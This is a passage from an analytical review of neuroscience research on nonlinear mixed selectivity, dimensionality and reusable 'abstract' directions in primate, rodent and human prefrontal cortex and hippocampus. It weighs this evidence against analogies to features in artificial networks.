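The poor accuracy at the start was unavoidable. Before any object appears, only the task type varies, so removing the average difference between tasks removes all the information. A linear readout is still limited later in the trial. If every neuron has the same average in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of neurons. That sum therefore cannot be above threshold in every recognition condition and below it in every recall condition. It can still classify all but one condition correctly, because a single extreme value can balance the averages.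 Ignoring noise, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 with two conditions, 7/8 with eight and 23/24 with 24. This rising limit may partly explain why accuracy rose during the trial.

The analysis shows that the interaction terms carry a great deal of information about each variable. It doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex lacks a feature direction for task type. Removing the average difference between the two tasks eliminates any such direction from the data, but the monkeys' original neural responses could still have contained one.

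### Estimating the dimensionality

For the second analysis, Rigotti and colleagues used the firing rates in an 800-millisecond window in the middle of each delay. They trained linear readouts to give the same output on all trials of a condition, tested them on trials not used in training, and estimated the number N of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) dichotomies that a readout could make. Their estimate of the dimensionality is log₂ N. For comparison, they simulated a population of purely selective neurons with the same level of noise.

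The dimensionality of the recorded population's activity reached its maximum of 8 in the first delay. In the second delay, it came close to its maximum of 24, while that of the simulated population stayed below 8. The 2013 paper concluded that a linear readout could perform any two-way classification of the 24 conditions.

A population in which each neuron fires in only one condition would also reach a dimensionality of 24. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the recorded code was rather dense and that the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the dimensionality. This matters for the comparison with artificial networks because one-condition neurons would already be sparse features. However, dense neurons are still compatible with sparse directions in the population's activity.

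An estimate close to the maximum of 24 is good evidence against a dimensionality of 8 but poor evidence against 16. By Cover's formula, readouts from a population with a dimensionality of 8 can make at most 781,312 of the dichotomies, or about 4.7%, however many neurons it has. If readouts succeed on most dichotomies, there must be interaction terms. But with a dimensionality of 12, readouts can make half of all dichotomies if the conditions are in general position, and with 16 they can make 95%. The base-2 logarithms of those numbers of dichotomies are 23 and 23.9, both close to the maximum. The true dimensionality must be 24 only if a readout can make every dichotomy, which is difficult to establish from an estimated count.

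Noise pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. A weak interaction can add a dimension, but a readout can't use it to succeed on new trials without enough neurons to average out the noise. This is why the estimate grew with the number of neurons, and why it matters how Rigotti and colleagues assembled their population.

**Neurons from different sessions.** The electrodes did not record all the neurons at once, so Rigotti and colleagues built artificial trials from neurons recorded at different times in the same condition. This procedure loses the noise correlations between neurons that occur on real trials. If a readout averages 237 equally noisy neurons with independent noise, the average has 1/237 of the variance of a single neuron. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1, the average has about a tenth of a single neuron's variance, which is 25 times as much as with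 independent noise, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it. (A readout that subtracts some neurons from others may instead benefit from shared noise.) Rigotti and colleagues reported that the missing correlations did not seem to affect decoding accuracy appreciably. However, such a check can only use neurons recorded together, so it is less informative about populations of several hundred.

To study populations of more than 237 neurons, Rigotti and colleagues created new neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, a recorded neuron's responses to A, B, C and D could serve as a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This cannot turn separate effects into interactions, since a neuron that responds only to the first object will still do so after relabelling. But it can multiply the interactions already there. A single neuron that fires only for A followed by B would give rise to a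 neuron for each of the 12 ordered pairs, which is enough for the maximum dimensionality within one task type. They checked that relabelling did not add artificial dimensions to their data. The extrapolation still assumes that the objects are interchangeable, so that for every neuron that prefers C, the wider population contains similar neurons for A, B and D.

The task type changed only every 100 to 150 trials, and a neuron's overall responsiveness may drift over a session. A drift that scaled all of a neuron's responses up or down could therefore look like an interaction between object and task. Switching back and forth between blocks gives some protection against this. Of the 16 interaction dimensions, 11 involve the task type. I would trust the other five more, because they involve only the two objects, which changed from trial to trial.

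The task's design sets the maximum of 24 dimensions. Ten objects instead of four would give 180 conditions and a maximum of 180 dimensions, of which separate effects could supply 20. We can't tell from the data how close to 180 the same neurons would get. Tye and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2013 paper, write that populations often reach the maximum a task allows, but that laboratory tasks typically involve few variables, sometimes only one or two.

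None of these problems seriously weakens the conclusion that the population had many more dimensions than separate effects could produce. The claim that it had all 24 dimensions is less secure, and the result is not a measurement of the prefrontal cortex's capacity.

### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

Rigotti and colleagues compared correct trials with error trials and looked for signs that the monkeys used the interaction terms. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the comparison covers only the 12 conditions of the recall task and the 121 neurons with enough error trials.

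The estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Rigotti and colleagues checked several uninteresting explanations for the drop. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, and changes in average firing rate, single-neuron variability, or how densely the population fired could not account for the drop.

The monkeys didn't seem to have forgotten the objects either. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on new correct trials. A separate test showed that this wasn't just because the decoder's accuracy was too high for a difference to appear.

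To find out what had been lost on error trials, they split each neuron's response into its separate effects and its interaction terms. Dimensionality was still higher on correct trials than on error trials when they kept only the interaction terms, but the difference was no longer significant when they kept only the separate effects. The second comparison has less room to show a difference, because separate effects supply at most 7 of the 12 dimensions, but an analysis of the population's main directions of variation also supported the conclusion that the loss was in the interaction terms.

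So on error trials the population still encoded the identity of both objects but had lost some of the combinations. One would expect this if downstream neurons need those combinations to produce the right eye movements.

The drop in dimensionality on error trials could also occur because interaction terms are fragile. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that neurons mix task variables with influences that the experimenter doesn't control, and that too much variation in these influences disrupts the interaction terms. They argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such variation than purely selective ones. In that case, a lapse of attention could disrupt the interaction terms and independently make the monkey respond incorrectly, for instance by disturbing its control of its eyes. The drop in dimensionality would then predict errors without causing them.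 The incorrect response cannot have caused the drop, however, since the drop was already present in the middle of the delay, before the test began.

### How common nonlinear mixing is

Later recordings have mostly found nonlinear mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex, but the amount has varied widely. The lowest figures come from Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*. Two monkeys saw a white square, waited three seconds and saw another. If both squares were in the same place, the monkey had to keep looking at the centre of the screen; otherwise, it had to look at the second square. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its preference among locations depended on whether the square came first or second.

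Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) met this criterion, as did 29 of 654 neurons (4.4%) in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that is active in many of the same tasks. The significance level was 5%, so about 5% of neurons would pass the test by chance even if none had an interaction term. Parietal neurons may therefore have no nonlinear mixing in this task. In prefrontal cortex, chance would produce about 20 false positives, so the 35 neurons are probably a real but small excess. When Dang and colleagues equalised how selective the two areas were overall, the prefrontal share was still higher, at 8.6% against 6.6%. Comparing responses to the first square with activity during the delay gave 11.5% for prefrontal and 5.7% for parietal neurons.

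They also mention an earlier study from their laboratory in which nonlinear mixing emerged as monkeys learned working memory tasks. The proportion of neurons that showed it was again modest, and close to zero in some versions of the task.

The share was considerably higher in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* reports on two monkeys that performed two attention tasks and a memory task in the same session. Of the recording channels, 22% showed an interaction between task and position, 38% showed effects of both task and position without an interaction, 32% showed only a task effect and 6% only a position effect. The criterion was stricter than the one Dang and colleagues used.

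Each channel picked up several neurons, though, so two purely selective neurons on one channel will look like linear mixing. They cannot produce an interaction, but a single nonlinear neuron can make the whole channel count as nonlinear. The attention tasks also had on-screen landmarks that were absent from the memory task, so an effect of "task" may be partly visual.

The prefrontal cortex also contains purely selective neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some neurons responded only to number, only to one of the two positions in the sequence, or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these.

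These percentages are hard to generalize because they depend on the variables, the number of trials and the statistical threshold. A low percentage also does not imply low dimensionality. Among 237 neurons, 8.7% is about 20, which could in principle supply all 16 interaction dimensions of the 2013 task if the neurons differed enough from one another. But a readout could use those interactions only if they were strong enough to rise above the noise. In the task with the white squares, the interactions seem to have been weak at the population level. Dang and colleagues found that the plane containing the activity patterns for the locations turned by only about 17 degrees between the first and second squares in prefrontal cortex, and by about 11 degrees in parietal cortex.

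### Whether other errors follow the same pattern

Dang and colleagues also looked for weaker interaction terms on error trials and didn't find them. They measured the strength of an interaction by its F ratio, which compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation between trials of the same condition. In prefrontal cortex, the average F ratio was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials.

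This is a failure to replicate the 2013 result, but a weak one. An F ratio of about 1 is expected when there is no interaction, so the average neuron in this comparison had no detectable nonlinear mixing that could decline on error trials. Dang and colleagues caution that nonlinear mixing may have been too rare for a further decline to show, and that they had fewer error trials than correct ones. Their result does show that monkeys can perform a working memory task, and fail at it, with very little nonlinear mixing of the variables the experimenters chose. That counts against the idea that every complex task depends on such mixing.

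Errors can have other neural signatures. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, found two nearly independent sets of directions in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys, one for remembering a target and one for preparing a movement. Both contained less information about the target on error trials, whereas in the 2013 recordings the information about the objects was intact on error trials. Spike timing may also matter. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, recorded from the frontal cortex of macaques that had to remember two items in order. The relation between the neurons' spikes and theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, depended on an item's place in the sequence. This relation broke down on error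 trials, a change that an analysis of average firing rates would miss.

Some evidence from outside monkey prefrontal cortex supports the link between mixing and performance. *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* cites a study in which mixed neurons in several areas at the back of the mouse brain predicted accuracy from trial to trial. In its own experiment with people, nonlinear mixing of colour and orientation predicted accuracy on an exclusive-or task among participants who had earlier received feedback on the combination of features. But on average, these participants were no more accurate than those who had received feedback on each feature separately. One possible reason is that people can put an exclusive-or rule into words and solve the task in two steps.

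All of this evidence is correlational. To test causation, an experimenter would have to weaken the interaction terms without changing the separate effects, then check whether the animal makes the errors the theory predicts. Silencing neurons would not achieve this in a dense mixed code, because the same spikes carry both. The experimenter would need to control many neurons individually in each condition, or find a treatment that affects only the interactions.

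### Whether the mixing is random, and what learning does to it

The 2010 model of Rigotti and colleagues needed only random connections. To test whether real neurons look randomly connected, researchers usually measure each neuron's sensitivity to every variable and interaction, then plot the neuron as a point with those values as coordinates. Randomly connected neurons should form a shapeless cloud. Tye and colleagues say researchers often see this, although in some experiments the neurons fall into clusters with similar responses.

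Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) made a more demanding comparison in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties of the Prefrontal Cortex*. Prefrontal neurons had more structure and more mixed selectivity than a model with random connections could produce. The model matched the recordings much better when they added Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Through this learning, a cell that happens to receive slightly more input for one combination than for others can come to respond to it much more strongly. Random wiring may therefore produce the initial mixing, which experience then shapes.

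Two other recordings also indicate that experience can increase mixing. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice ran through a virtual maze and had to combine a remembered cue with a later one to decide which way to turn. The experimenters also studied untrained mice that ran through the same maze with the same combinations of cues but had no decision to make. They concluded that mixed cells emerged through learning, which makes it unlikely that the cells merely reflected visual adaptation to the first cue. Dang and colleagues found an increase within single sessions. As their monkeys became familiar with the locations used that day, the average F ratio of the interaction rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal cortex and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal cortex.

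The most detailed evidence on learning, from 2026, seems at first to point the other way. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from 376 neurons in two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Under an exclusive-or rule, they were rewarded when blue was followed by a square or green by a diamond, but not for the other two combinations. They only had to keep their gaze steady, but they increasingly looked away when no reward was coming, which ended the trial and showed that they were learning the rule.

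Early in learning, a decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or combination from the population. The experimenters could not distinguish the neurons' sensitivities from those in a random model, one of their two models. By the last of four learning stages, decoding had become worse for colour, shape and the shape's width, which never affected the reward, but had not changed for the exclusive-or combination. The neurons' sensitivities had moved from the random model towards the structured one, in which neurons respond strongly only to that combination.

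Separability also fell. The experimenters measured it as the average accuracy over the 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Unlike the count from 2013, this average can fall without the loss of a dimension, if the conditions move closer together relative to the noise. But the share of the variation along a single direction also rose, from 47% to 58%. The electrodes moved between sessions, so the comparison is between different samples of neurons, not the same cells over time.

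The signal that remained is itself an interaction term, like the reversal neuron's in the table of invented firing rates, so nonlinear mixing did not give way to pure selectivity. Yet a population of such neurons has low dimensionality, and the one direction it uses has a simple meaning, that a reward is coming. Learning can therefore turn an interaction into something much like a feature. The experimenters acknowledge that the direction in this case might reflect the expectation of reward or preparation for a movement.

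They avoided that problem in a second experiment by looking at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether it would be rewarded. They added two new colours that followed the same rule as the old ones. At first many neurons distinguished mainly between old and new colours, perhaps because the new ones were unfamiliar. In the second stage the neurons' sensitivities again looked random, and over the last two stages they narrowed towards the only variable that mattered, which was the shape that the colour made rewarding.

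These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 2013 paper, in which the monkeys were well trained and their prefrontal activity still had close to the maximum dimensionality. The experimenters suggest that the training explains the difference. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the first day and practised only that task, whereas other laboratories often teach a task in parts or present several tasks in blocks, so a variable may be irrelevant at first and important later. The tasks also differed in that the 2013 monkeys needed both objects and the task type to respond correctly, while in the later experiment the width of the shape was never useful.

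Tye and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect something like this. A network trained for one task needs only the mixtures used in that task, so its dimensionality doesn't have to be very high even if the task is complex. On this view, learning can strengthen some interactions and eliminate others, and whether dimensionality rises or falls depends on how many the animal still needs. The experimenters found the same trend towards fewer dimensions when they reanalysed older recordings from before and after monkeys learned a matching task. But nobody in these studies varied the number of tasks while holding everything else constant, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

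## Recordings that find reusable directions in the same areas

The monkeys in the 2013 recordings knew every condition well, so the experiment couldn't show whether their prefrontal activity would have helped them in a new one. High dimensionality alone doesn't guarantee that it would. With one neuron for each condition, a readout that learns to tell object A from object B in task 1 performs at chance in task 2, because grouping the conditions by object and grouping them by the exclusive-or of object and task both fit what the readout learned in task 1. If both groupings are equally easy to read from the population, nothing in the activity favours grouping by object.

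In task 2, every answer that is right for the object is wrong for exclusive-or, so the readout's accuracies on the two always add up to 100%. A population that helps the readout generalize about the object therefore lowers its accuracy on exclusive-or by the same amount. Conversely, the structured model from *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* favours exclusive-or, and readouts for colour or shape alone do worse than chance on new conditions. So a brain can't have directions that generalize for every grouping, and should ideally favour those that will still matter in new situations.

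### Cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed two measures of how strongly a population's activity favours a grouping of conditions. The main one, cross-condition generalization, is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over all ways of choosing the training conditions. They call a variable abstract if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions in activity space. Ordinary decoding is a weaker test because the decoder trains on some trials of every condition, so it only has to cope with noise between trials.

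The parallelism score measures, without a readout, how closely the arrows between paired conditions align. Each arrow runs from a condition on one side of a dichotomy to its partner on the other side. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Eight conditions give four arrows, and the cosines are averaged over the six pairs of arrows. There are 24 ways to choose the partners, and the score is the highest average among them.

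The earlier model of two objects and two tasks shows how the two measures behave. It places each condition at (ax, by, cxy), where a is the object effect, b is the task effect and c is the interaction. Suppose every condition lies 3 units from the centre and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If a = b and c = 0, the conditions form a flat square. If a = b = 2 and c = 1, the square is slightly bent. If all three strengths are equal, the conditions form a regular tetrahedron, which is roughly the shape that random positions produce when there are many neurons. The arrow from object B to object A is (2a, 0, 2c) in one task and (2a, 0, −2c) in the other, so the parallelism score for the object is (a² − c²) / (a² + c²).

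| Arrangement | Object, trained on all conditions | Exclusive-or, trained on all conditions | Object, trained in one task and tested in the other | Parallelism score for the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat square | 98% | 70% | 98% | 1 |
| Slightly bent square | 98% | 84% | 91% | 0.6 |
| Fully scrambled | 96% | 96% | 50% | 0 |

Exclusive-or decoding reaches 70% on the flat square because a straight boundary can still get three of the four corners right. Bending the square makes exclusive-or much easier to decode and reduces generalization only modestly. Only scrambling the square destroys generalization completely, and even that barely affects ordinary decoding of the object. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of distortions that leave both separability and cross-condition generalization high.

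The two measures can disagree. Even if the arrows are parallel, the conditions left out of training may lie too close together for the readout to tell them apart, or irregular noise may tilt its boundary. The boundary may also be in the wrong place if the directions for object and task are not at right angles.

### Monkeys that inferred a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to recordings from two monkeys that had to notice unannounced changes of rule. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal images. It had to release the button after two of the images and keep holding it after the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for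 two of them. Four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, reward and action.

The monkeys usually got the first image wrong after the context changed. They then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were not relearning each image separately. This suggests they had inferred the change of context, although Bernardi and colleagues point out that a very large table of remembered trial sequences would also allow this performance.

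They recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, which is important for memory; 414 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the area recorded in 2013; and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they also count as prefrontal. The first analysis used a 900-millisecond window that ended before the neurons could respond to the new image, so the eight conditions were those of the previous trial. A linear readout could make most of the 35 dichotomies that split the conditions into two groups of four. Separability was 70% in the hippocampus, 75% in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 74% in the anterior cingulate.

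Context and reward generalized across conditions in all three areas. The action generalized in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although ordinary decoding could identify it there.

Few other dichotomies generalized, as expected from the design of the test. Each test left out one condition from each side of a dichotomy. Swapping those two conditions gives another dichotomy with the same training data but the opposite correct answers for the left-out conditions. Accuracies therefore come in pairs that add up to 100%, and the average over all 35 dichotomies must be 50% in any population. The informative result is that the dichotomies that generalized best were mainly the ones that mattered in the task.

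Bernardi and colleagues then tested whether an undistorted box could explain the recordings. They built artificial populations with the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until context, reward and action generalized as well as in the recordings. In 100 repetitions for each area, separability never reached the recorded value. The real arrangement therefore seems to be a distorted box, with interaction terms that make more dichotomies separable while leaving several directions reusable. The artificial noise was equal in all directions, unlike real noise, so the exact size of the difference in separability is uncertain.

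After the image appeared, separability rose to 88% or 89% in all three areas. With a flat box, a linear readout can make seven of the dichotomies perfectly, but it gets one of the eight conditions wrong in 24 others and two wrong in the remaining four, so separability could not exceed 88.6% even without noise. Noisy neurons with a flat arrangement would be very unlikely to reach this ceiling.

Some of the rise, however, may simply reflect the choice of variables. A neuron that responds only to one image is purely selective if image is one of the variables. If the variables are context, reward and action, the same neuron has an interaction term, because the image calls for a different action in each context. Using image and context as the variables makes image a separate effect, but the right action then becomes an interaction. Some interaction therefore remains whichever variables one chooses,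 but an interaction can also have a reusable direction, as the action did in all three areas in this window.

Context, by contrast, had a reusable format in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex while the monkey waited, but a much more mixed one around the time it decided. At that later time, ordinary decoding still identified context with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. Generalization was only weakly above chance in the anterior cingulate, whereas the hippocampus kept a more reusable direction for context. Bernardi and colleagues think the prefrontal change may occur because the monkey has to combine context with the image nonlinearly to choose an action, but they could not test this directly because the decision came too soon after the image.

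Because the rules changed in blocks, the neurons may have tracked time rather than context, as Walters (2020) pointed out in a commentary also headed *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. A slow drift that adds the same amount to a neuron's firing rate in every condition would look exactly like a reusable direction for context. But the contexts alternated many times, so a steady drift should largely cancel out. The loss of generalization after the image also counts against drift as the main explanation for dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, because a drift wouldn't disappear within a second.

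### What the error trials showed

On error trials, cross-condition generalization for context before the image appeared was lower by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus, 6.9 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 6.5 in the anterior cingulate. All three drops were significant, but ordinary decoding of context did not fall significantly. This suggests that the monkeys still had the information but in a less reusable format.

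The sizes of the drops support this less well than the significance tests do. Ordinary decoding fell by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points, which in the prefrontal areas is nearly as much as generalization fell. These estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for generalization, which is enough to explain why the drops weren't significant. Bernardi and colleagues established that the context signal generalized less well before errors, but it remains open whether the monkeys had also lost some of the information.

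The 2013 recordings linked errors to weaker interaction terms, while these recordings link them to a less reusable direction. The findings are compatible because the monkeys needed different information. In 2013 they were remembering a particular combination of objects, while here they were waiting for an image and needed to know which rules applied to all four images. Here, too, the change in the neurons may not have caused the errors. The conditions were also new only to the readout. The monkeys had met all eight many times, so the experiment did not test whether a reusable direction helps an animal in a new situation.

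### Splitting the activity into separate components

If a population has reusable directions, it should be possible to find weighted sums of its neurons that each follow one variable. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed a method for this. It starts from the same decomposition as the interaction term in a single neuron's tuning, but applies it to the whole population over time:

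X = X(time) + X(stimulus) + X(decision) + X(interaction) + X(noise)

X is the matrix of all the neurons' activity, and X(time) is the part that changes during a trial in the same way in every condition. For each of the other parts except noise, the method likewise looks for a few weighted sums of the neurons from which one can reconstruct that part and nothing else. For the stimulus, it chooses matrices D and F to minimize

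‖X(stimulus) − F D X‖²

where D reads the components from the full activity and F maps them back onto the neurons. Ordinary principal component analysis also compresses activity into a few components, but it ignores the task variables, so its components are usually mixed.

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings. Two came from monkey prefrontal cortex, with 832 neurons recorded while the monkeys compared two vibrations and 956 while they compared two locations. The other two, with 437 and 214 neurons, came from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that chose between two water ports based on a smell. Most neurons had mixed response patterns, but the components separated almost perfectly and captured nearly as much variance as ordinary principal components.

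Between 65% and 90% of the signal variance (the variance left after allowing for noise) reflected the passage of time in the trial and did not depend on the condition. The stimulus, the decision and their interaction shared the remaining 10% to 35%, so the interaction alone accounted for less than that. This small share doesn't contradict the 2013 result, because even weak interactions can add dimensions. The method also counts any interaction between stimulus and time as part of the stimulus component, so it underestimates nonlinear mixing in the broader sense that includes time.

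The interaction components had simple meanings. In the rats' simpler smell task, they were by far the largest condition-dependent components, and they showed whether the rat got a reward. Reward is an exclusive-or of smell and choice, since a left choice is correct for one smell and wrong for the other. Before any reward arrived in the harder task, which used mixtures of two odours, one interaction component followed the pattern expected of a measure of the rat's confidence. For the monkeys that compared locations, Kobak and colleagues describe the interaction components as stimulus components in disguise. The second location was either the same as the first or opposite to it, so the first location and the answer "same" or "different" together determined the second.

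These examples weaken the case for treating an interaction term as evidence of a meaningless blend, because the experimenter's list of variables may leave out the one the neurons represent.

Each component was spread over the whole population rather than confined to a group of specialized cells, and a search for clusters of neurons found only one cluster in each data set. Directions for different variables were mostly close to perpendicular, but 38 of the 277 pairs that Kobak and colleagues examined were significantly non-perpendicular. They needed at least about 100 neurons to separate the components, and they expect to need more with additional task variables because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially.

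### Categories, numbers and human inference

A task that requires only categorization may need very few of the available dimensions. Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, found that the dimensionality of activity during a categorization task fell progressively from sensory through intermediate to frontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex led in representing the categories, but MIT News reported that several other areas also often showed substantial category activity.

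Earl Miller worked on both this study and the 2013 one. Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018) suggests that the two can be reconciled if prefrontal neurons use whatever dimensionality the goal requires. This is plausible because remembering two objects in order requires many more distinctions than choosing a category. But this explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers work out beforehand how many dimensions a task requires.

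*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* provides a more specific test, cross-condition generalization. Two monkeys saw two displays of one, three or nine dots and judged whether the numbers were the same. A coloured cue shown only afterwards indicated whether "same" meant releasing a bar or holding it, so they had to decide before they could plan a movement.

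The experimenters trained a readout to tell "same" from "different" on trials with two of the numbers, then tested it on trials that involved the third. Accuracy was well above chance whichever number they left out. As with exclusive-or, neither number alone gives the answer, so this is another interaction with a reusable direction. Of the 117 neurons selective for the decision, 68 were selective for nothing else that the experimenters tested, so mixed neurons alone don't explain the result.

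For the numbers themselves, however, a readout trained on one position in the sequence could identify the number in that position but failed on the other. Many single neurons had similar preferences in both positions, but that was not enough to give the population a reusable direction for number. A population can therefore have a reusable direction for one variable but not for another on the same trials.

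In people, the clearest evidence for reusable directions comes from the hippocampus. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded from the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients who had to infer hidden rules. Several task variables had reusable directions at the same time, but only in the hippocampus and only after the patients learned to make the inference. The result was similar whether the patients learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions.

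The patient recordings only partly reproduce the monkey findings, because they show no comparable result in medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate. Practice may explain the difference, since the monkeys were fully proficient before the recordings began and the patients were still learning. Human medial frontal neurons do represent context. Courellis (2025) reports that their state just after an instruction predicts how much switching tasks impairs a person's performance.

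Other studies find hippocampal codes that generalize, though single neurons contribute in different ways. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from people who chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons had mixed responses to gaze direction and the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, but the population's geometry still allowed generalization. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, by contrast, most neurons responded either to the picture or to the question the person had to answer about it, and purely selective neurons like these automatically provide reusable directions.

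Whether the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex has the more reusable representation differs between experiments. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues gave mice a series of problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex stayed similar from one problem to the next, while hippocampal activity depended more on the details of each. By contrast, in the monkeys with the hidden context, the hippocampus had the more reusable direction once the image had appeared.

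### Tasks and training that favour reuse

Experience creates some of these directions. Kobak and colleagues also analyzed recordings made before the monkeys learned to compare locations. In these recordings, the monkeys saw the same squares but had no decision to make, and the decision and memory components were absent.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracks this change in its second experiment, with the two added colours. At first, prefrontal neurons had unrelated preferences for the old and new colours that called for the same shape (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the last stage of learning, the correlation had risen to 0.37, and a readout trained on one pair of colours did about as well on the other pair as ordinary decoding did. Ordinary decoding had not changed over the same period, so the neurons had aligned their existing information about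 the rule across the two pairs rather than gained more.

This took weeks for the colours, but a readout for the exclusive-or of rule and shape worked across both colour pairs from the first stage. The experimenters attribute the difference to the shapes, which stayed the same when the colours changed. The monkeys also learned the meaning of the new colours faster than that of the original ones, as expected if they could reuse part of what they knew.

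The amount of training probably matters less than what the training rewards. Patients can reach a reusable arrangement through instruction, without weeks of practice, and neural activity in the highly trained monkeys of the 2013 study still had many dimensions. This fits the still untested suggestion that practice on a single structure favours a few reusable directions, while tasks that require remembering particular combinations or switching between conflicting rules favour more mixing.

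Reusable directions and nonlinear mixing coexist in prefrontal cortex, so the third premise of the argument from the brain is false as a general claim. A code can rely on nonlinear mixtures and still have parts that are meaningful separately. But the evidence for such parts is limited to a handful of variables, most with only two values and all chosen by experimenters who knew what the animal had to do. Three reusable directions among 35 dichotomies are far from a complete catalogue of a population's activity.

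## Surveys across brain regions, and the places where neurons do look specialized

Nearly all the recordings discussed so far come from the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus. The analogy between the prefrontal cortex and artificial networks is weaker if neurons in most other regions specialize, because the prefrontal cortex would then be an unusual model for a network. Finding that most of the brain mixes variables would remove that objection.

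### Categorical and category-free populations

A population is categorical if its neurons fall into functional groups, so that each neuron responds much like the others in its group and unlike the rest. It is category-free if responses vary from neuron to neuron without forming groups. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, apply both terms to mixed neurons, because neurons can form groups without being purely selective. If half of a population fires only for object A in task 1 and the other half only for object B in task 2, the population is categorical even though every neuron has an interaction term. If each neuron instead adds an object effect and a task effect in its own random proportions, no neuron has an interaction term, but the population is category-free.

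Researchers test for random connections using plots with one point per neuron, and these plots can also show groups of neurons as clumps. A clustering algorithm will divide any set of points into clumps, so experimenters need to know how good the clumps look when no groups exist. To measure this, they usually run the same algorithm on artificial neurons drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same centre and spread as the data.

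Two studies of rats had opposite results. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex while rats made decisions based on sights and sounds. Sensitivities to the task variables seemed to be distributed randomly across neurons. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, studied the orbitofrontal cortex of rats whose decisions depended on both perception and reward. They found distinct groups of neurons, and each group's responses matched one quantity, such as confidence, in a simple model of the rats' choices. Neurons that send output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, carried a single quantity, the overall value of an option.

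The orbitofrontal result is awkward for the argument from the brain, because it comes from frontal cortex and looks similar to what the strong feature hypothesis would predict. Hirokawa and colleagues proposed that frontal neurons form a sparse representation with more elements than the minimum needed. Their result also depends on describing the neurons with the right variables. An experimenter who used only stimulus and choice would have seen interaction terms and might have called the same cells nonlinear mixed neurons, as with the confidence signal that Kobak and colleagues found in rats.

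The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed and heated workshop on this continuing disagreement at a 2023 neuroscience conference. One objection to the reports of specialized neurons is that many came from single-electrode experiments, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of things. But there is also recent evidence that neurons form groups. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found significantly more structure in both medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex than a single cloud of neurons would produce. Each neuron's profile covered four types of trial at four moments, so the groups may differ in when their neurons fire as well as in what they respond to.

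### A survey of mouse cortex

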